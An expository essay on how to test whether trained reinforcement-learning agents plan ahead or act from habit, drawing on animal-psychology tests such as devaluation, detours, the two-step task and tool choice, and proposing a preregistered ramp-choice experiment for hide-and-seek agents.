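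In reinforcement learning, a model-based learner predicts what each action will lead to and compares the predictions when it has to choose. A model-free learner, such as DQN, stores a value for each action and adjusts it in response to reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, match model-based learning to what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, and model-free learning to habit. They point out that both produce similar choices in most laboratory tasks, so an experimenter has to find a situation where the two would choose differently.

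| Test | What changes after training | Agent with foresight | Agent with only a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | One of two rewards loses its value | Chooses the action that leads to the other reward | Chooses as before |
| Changed link | Two actions swap their results | Switches once it has seen the swap | Repeats the action that used to pay |
| Detour | A wall blocks the usual route | Takes the shortest open route at the first attempt | Gets stuck, or searches by trial and error |
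| New problem | The task is unlike any in training | Can succeed on the first trial | Succeeds only by luck until reward teaches it |
| Tool choice | A working tool lies beside a similar useless one | Chooses the working tool | Chooses at random or by a familiar feature |

### How these tests can go wrong

In the standard devaluation experiment, an animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and watches which lever the animal presses when neither delivers anything. If the levers still delivered pellets, the animal could learn during the test that one now leads to something unpleasant. The experiment uses two levers because an animal that had merely lost its appetite would press both less. Akam and colleagues report that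 early in training, animals tend to press the lever for the unattractive flavour less, but that they can stop doing so after extensive practice.

A trained agent needs some way to learn that the reward has lost its value. Suppose that eating a red pellet was worth 1 to a Q-learning agent and pressing the left lever, which delivers a red pellet, was worth 0.9. The researcher puts the agent next to some red pellets that now give a reward of −1. The value of eating one falls to −1, but the agent hasn't pressed the lever since, so the lever's value stays at 0.9 and the agent will keep pressing it out of habit, which the test should expose. However, DQN also trains on stored experience. If the agent replays an old lever press before the test, the lever's value will fall, and the agent will avoid the lever without looking ahead. The researcher therefore has to switch off replay between the devaluation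 and the test.

Some learners pass a devaluation test even without replay. One kind stores expectations of how often each later state tends to follow an action, and multiplies them by the current rewards to value that action. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that a model-free rule can learn these expectations, known as the successor representation, and that the resulting values respond to devaluation. The agent predicts which states will follow an action, but it doesn't work out the action's consequences step by step.

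This kind of learner has more trouble when the link between an action and its result changes, because its stored expectations are based on the old link. Suppose the left door has always led to food. The researcher empties both rooms, swaps where the doors lead, and lets the agent walk through each door once. The researcher then puts the food back in its usual room. An agent that uses what it saw will take the right-hand door. But if training included many such swaps, the agent may just have learned to change doors after a swap.

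In a detour test, suppose the maze agent has the key and is ten steps from the reward, where its position is worth 0.39 and the square behind it is worth 0.35. If a wall now blocks the corridor ahead, an agent that follows its old values will push against the wall, or step back and then return. An agent that looks ahead will keep walking away from the door until it reaches the side passage. The detour should begin by leading away from the goal, since otherwise an agent that always heads for the goal may find the detour by accident. If walls moved around in the training mazes, the network may have learned low values for blocked corridors, and these could guide it around the wall without foresight.

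First-trial tests depend on what counts as a new problem. Halina describes how psychologists keep animals from seeing a problem beforehand and choose problems that the animals are unlikely to meet in everyday life. New objects alone do not make a problem new. In a 1949 experiment, Harlow offered monkeys two objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after a set number of trials. Experienced monkeys guessed on the first trial with each new pair and then chose correctly every time. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports the same pattern in a trained agent that chose between pairs of pictures it had never seen, with its weights frozen, and describes this as "an implicit understanding of the task structure". But the agent had practised this type of problem for many thousands of episodes, and reward could have trained it to keep choosing a picture that had been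 rewarded and otherwise switch to the other one.

Another experiment in the paper looks even more like foresight. In each episode, the agent made five choices among eleven options. Nine gave 1 point, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave at most 1, but its exact value revealed which option gave 5. The agent learned to choose the eleventh option first, which on average earned 0.85 points less than picking one of the others at random, and then to collect 5 points on every remaining turn. The agent didn't need to work this out from the rules, as a person might, because the same option had been informative in every training episode, so training could reinforce choosing it first.

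In a tool-choice test, an agent may prefer the working tool for reasons other than foresight. Halina cites a 2018 study by St Clair and colleagues, which found that New Caledonian crows get food faster with hooked tools than with straight ones, whatever the material or type of food. A crow with a general liking for hooks would pass a test in which only the hook works. Adding a task in which the hook is useless would help control for this. It also helps to watch how the subject uses the tool. The crow Betty sometimes bent a wire and then tried to lift the bucket with the end she had left straight, which would be unexpected if she understood what hooks do.

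### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only one result per subject, because the change is unexpected only the first time. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that allows a similar test on every trial. On each trial, each of 17 people first chose between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own coloured screen, but on 30% of trials it led to the other symbol's screen. On the coloured screen, the person chose between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so there was always something to learn.

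A trial is informative when the person's first choice leads to the screen it rarely leads to and they then win money. Someone who repeats whatever came before a reward will make the same first choice again, but someone who uses the link between choices and screens will switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the screen where they won.

A simplified version has just one option on each screen. Call the first choices A and B, and their usual screens a and b. All values start at 0.5, and each result moves a value halfway towards 1 for a reward or towards 0 for none. The habit learner updates the value of its first choice directly. The planner updates the value V of the screen it reached, and calculates

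Q(A) = 0.7 V(a) + 0.3 V(b)  and  Q(B) = 0.3 V(a) + 0.7 V(b)

If the learner chooses A, reaches screen b and wins, V(b) rises to 0.75. The planner's value for A is then 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.575, and its value for B is 0.15 + 0.525 = 0.675. The table shows all four possibilities after a choice of A.

| Screen and result | Habit: value of A, value of B | Planner: value of A, value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | 0.75, 0.50: repeats A | 0.675, 0.575: repeats A |
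| Unusual screen, reward | 0.75, 0.50: repeats A | 0.575, 0.675: switches to B |
| Usual screen, no reward | 0.25, 0.50: switches to B | 0.325, 0.425: switches to B |
| Unusual screen, no reward | 0.25, 0.50: switches to B | 0.425, 0.325: repeats A |

A reward makes a habit learner more likely to repeat its first choice whichever screen followed, but it makes a planner less likely to repeat that choice if the screen was unusual. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in people who each completed 201 trials. Reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect also depended on whether the screen was unusual. In a model that mixed the two kinds of learning, the median weight was 61% on model-free (habit) values and 39% on model-based (planning) values.

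*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) applied the same reasoning to GPT-3, an early large language model. It described the task to GPT-3 and concluded from the model's choices that it relied on "a deliberate model-based approach".

### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues showed by simulation that the planner's pattern can appear without planning. Consider this fixed rule, which they call "reward-as-cue":

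- After a reward on screen a, choose A.
- After a reward on screen b, choose B.
- After no reward on screen a, choose B.
- After no reward on screen b, choose A.

The rule gives the planner's choice in all four situations in the table. An agent can learn the rule by model-free trial and error if it treats the last result as part of the current situation. The agent then doesn't need to know where A and B lead, just as a driver can learn to stop at a red light without thinking about collisions.

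This rule uses only the most recent trial, whereas a planner's values reflect several earlier ones, so a longer stretch of choices can distinguish them. A subtler habit is much harder to detect. Akam and colleagues' "latent-state" agent uses its recent results to estimate which screen currently gives better rewards, then makes the choice it associates with that situation. It earned about as much reward as the planner, and its choices depended on past trials in much the same way. The researchers could separate the two by fitting both models to simulated data, but unlike in real experiments, they had 10 sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent and knew that one of the models was exactly right.

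The simple habit learner from the table can seem to plan in some versions of the task. In the main version Akam and colleagues studied, each choice leads to its usual screen 80% of the time. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap every 50 trials. The learner is rewarded on the unusual screen in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of trials when it makes the better choice, and in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% when it makes the worse one. Rewards on unusual screens therefore tend to follow bad choices. The learner makes many of these when it has no strong preference, so it is relatively likely to switch on the next trial anyway, which can look like planning. This false sign of planning disappeared when the analysis accounted for whether each choice was the better one.

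The original task is also a weak test for trained agents, because training them to maximise reward on it would do little to favour planning. In the simulations, the habit learner won on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning brought no advantage on this task. In the version with clearer differences between the screens, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%, but that version also increases the reward from sophisticated habits.

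Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the human results, because people usually hear how the task works beforehand and complete only about 200 trials. They worry more about animals that have trained for a long time. The concern applies even more to reinforcement-learning agents, which can practise a task for as long as researchers can pay for the computation.

### What the trained agents had learned

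*Learning to reinforcement learn* used A2C, a model-free algorithm, to train an agent that had a memory and received its previous action and reward as inputs. The agent was trained on a two-step task in which the more rewarding screen differed from episode to episode. In testing, its choices fitted what the paper calls a "perfectly model-based profile". But the paper also cites Akam and colleagues' warning and adds that a model-free strategy with a suitable representation of the situation may be "how our network in fact operates". *Been There, Done That* (2018) later described the agent as having learned model-based control, "a remarkable result".

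Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained this kind of agent on a two-step task. For every trial, they plotted how strongly it preferred one action against how much the result changed that preference, and compared the plot with those of several known strategies. This comparison reveals more than counting repeated choices because strategies differ in how they handle surprise. In a simpler task, for example, a model-free learner changes its preference most when an action it disfavours is rewarded, whereas a learner that uses Bayesian inference changes little because it is already confident about which action is better.

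The agent's plot resembled that of Bayesian inference about which screen was currently more rewarding, not that of model-based learning. This supports the suspicion in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The agent still had more than a simple habit, since it combined evidence from many trials to infer something it could not observe. Akam and colleagues describe such an inferred state as a form of world model, but it does not predict what each action will do, which is the ability the two-step task was supposed to detect.

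One remedy is to let the links change as well, so that A sometimes starts leading mostly to screen b. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this version because it breaks the long-run connection between where a reward appeared and which choice is correct. A planner that keeps track of the links can adapt. But the remedy is incomplete for an agent with unlimited practice. Two possible sets of links and two possible more rewarding screens make four situations, and an agent could learn to recognise each one and respond with a fixed choice. Akam and colleagues say only that the change makes such strategies much more complicated.

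### Animal tests for trained agents

In 2019, Beyret and colleagues released a simulated world for animal-style tests, along with a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which kept its test tasks hidden from the entrants. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) describe a newer version. The agent moves around a square arena 40 times as wide as its body, collects rewarding objects, which stand in for food, and avoids punishing ones. Researchers can add walls, tunnels, ramps and movable boxes. The main set of 900 tasks covers spatial reasoning, memory, number and tool use. One task tests whether an agent keeps track of hidden objects. The agent can't move while a green ball drops behind a wall, and must then find the ball.

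*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared children aged 6 to 10 with the best agents from the competition on problems that were new to both. The children did better on most tests. The two groups were similar at basic navigation, but the agents did worse on detours and on finding objects that had gone out of sight. Both did badly on tool use.

The agents and children had similar navigation scores, which makes the agents' failures on detours more informative, because an agent that could not see the arena or steer would also have failed at navigation. Children of this age use tools every day, so their poor tool-use scores suggest that a simulated task can miss an ability the player has. The comparison also doesn't show that children learn better from the same experience, since they already had years of practice handling real objects.

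Voudouris and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some experiments in the environment were still too difficult for the best systems. Their tests included Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a model of its surroundings. During training, Dreamer-v3 uses this model to generate imagined experience, from which it learns a policy. It can then act on that policy directly, without looking ahead. Calling the training algorithm "model-based" therefore doesn't settle whether the trained agent has foresight.

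### A ramp experiment

Hide-and-seek agents that carried ramps to forts may have chosen them for what ramps do or because moving ramps had led to reward. A tool-choice test could separate these explanations, but OpenAI's original agents could not take it. Baker and colleagues report that the agents received the sizes of the boxes but only the positions and velocities of the ramps. A seeker therefore could not tell a ramp that was too short from one that was tall enough, however well it understood climbing. The test needs newly trained agents that also receive the height of every ramp, wall and overhead beam.

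In training, ramps come in two heights, and both work wherever they appear. High walls and low beams appear only in games without ramps. The agents therefore become familiar with all the parts but are never rewarded more for using one height of ramp than the other.

In each test trial, a single seeker starts midway between a tall ramp and a short one, with a hider behind a wall. In half of the trials the wall is high, and only the tall ramp reaches the top. In the other half the wall is low, but the ramps have to pass under a low beam, and only the short one fits. An agent that always chooses the tall ramp will therefore get 20 of 40 trials right, the same as an agent that guesses. The working ramp is on the left in half of the trials in each condition.

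Only the agent's first attempt at a layout counts, so every trial uses a new layout and a fresh copy of the agent, with its weights frozen and its memory cleared. This prevents the agent from carrying anything it learns in one trial into the next.

The researchers write down the scoring rule and the prediction before running any tests. The agent's choice is the first ramp it drags for at least a metre, and a trial in which it moves neither ramp counts as wrong. They predict that the agent will choose correctly in at least 28 of 40 trials, including at least 12 of the 20 in each condition. Without the second requirement, an agent that strongly prefers tall ramps could pass by getting all 20 high-wall trials right and only 8 of the others.

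The chance that an agent guessing between the ramps gets 28 or more right is

P(X ≥ 28) = [C(40, 28) + C(40, 29) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.008

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials are correct. This is about 1 in 120. For 27 or more, the chance is about 0.019, so 28 is the lowest score that a guesser would reach less than 1% of the time.

If an agent gets exactly 28 right and meets the requirement for each condition, guessing alone is an unlikely explanation, but the agent is far from reliable. Its true success rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. It might recognise the working ramp in 40% of layouts and guess in the rest, which would also give 70% on average. The researchers would need to look at which layouts it gets wrong, then test any pattern they find on new ones.

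### Why one agent is not enough

Forty trials with one agent test only one seed, so they give only one observation of the training method. In the picture-choice experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, 43% of 100 seeds with the best settings produced agents that performed as well as possible, compared with 26% for a simpler network. Baker and colleagues used three training runs. An ability that appears in 43% of seeds would be absent from all three runs nearly one time in five (0.57³ ≈ 0.19).

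Researchers should train perhaps ten agents, test each on 40 layouts and report ten separate scores. A total of 280 correct choices in 400 could come from ten agents that each got 28 right, or from four perfect agents and six that guess. If the researchers reported only the best agent, a score of 28 would be much weaker evidence, because at least one of ten guessing agents would reach it about 8% of the time.

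### What copies and resets make possible

An animal has only one first trial with a given problem, so psychologists who want forty first trials need forty animals, which differ in age, history and temperament. In the ramp experiment, all forty come from one agent. Researchers can also copy an agent and devalue a reward for only one of the copies, so that they differ in nothing else. Freezing the weights keeps the test from training the agent, though an agent with a memory can still learn within an episode.

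Resets also allow closely matched comparisons. Researchers can run a ramp trial, return everything to its starting position, change only the height of the wall and run the trial again. If the agent switches ramps, the wall's height caused the switch. But if the policy always chooses its highest-scoring action, the agent will do exactly the same thing every time an identical trial is repeated, so forty repeats count as only one observation.

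Researchers can check complete training records to see whether a supposedly new problem was really new. In the ramp experiment, they might find that a bug had occasionally put ramps next to high walls during training. The agent could then have learned from reward to choose tall ramps there, and its success would no longer be evidence of foresight. Researchers can also test versions of the agent saved earlier in training. If a version that has never learned to use ramps already drags the working ramp more often, the layouts must contain some cue unrelated to climbing.

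### When an agent fails because the test looks strange

An agent may have the ability being tested but fail such a test because the input is unfamiliar. In the recoloured Breakout games, for example, an agent can't show any strategy if it doesn't recognise the ball. Detour and tool-choice tests are especially prone to this problem because they rely on situations the agent did not meet in training.

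The ramp experiment can check whether the agent copes with new combinations by adding trials that contain them but require no choice. The researchers put two tall ramps near a high wall, or two short ones behind a low beam, and count how often the agent gets over the wall. If it succeeds in 95% of ordinary games and 90% of these trials, it can handle the unfamiliar scenes. A score of 20 out of 40 in the main test, where only one ramp works, would then suggest that it ignores the ramps' heights. If it gets over the wall in only 30% of the no-choice trials, the main test provides little evidence about its ability to choose.

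Researchers can also train the agent briefly on the choice itself and compare it with a new agent that starts from random weights, as OpenAI did with its shelter-building task. Rapid improvement would suggest that the agent had already learned something useful and needed only to adjust to the test. It would not show that the agent had foresight before the extra training. Once that training has rewarded the correct choice, success on the same kind of layout is no longer evidence of foresight.

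Making the test more familiar therefore has a drawback, because whatever the agent practises can become a habit. The training for the ramp experiment limits this problem by letting the agent practise with walls and ramps, but never both together. An agent that passes may still have learned a general rule about heights from this training. Researchers can test for a specific rule by giving another fresh copy of the agent layouts in which following the rule would lead it to the useless ramp.
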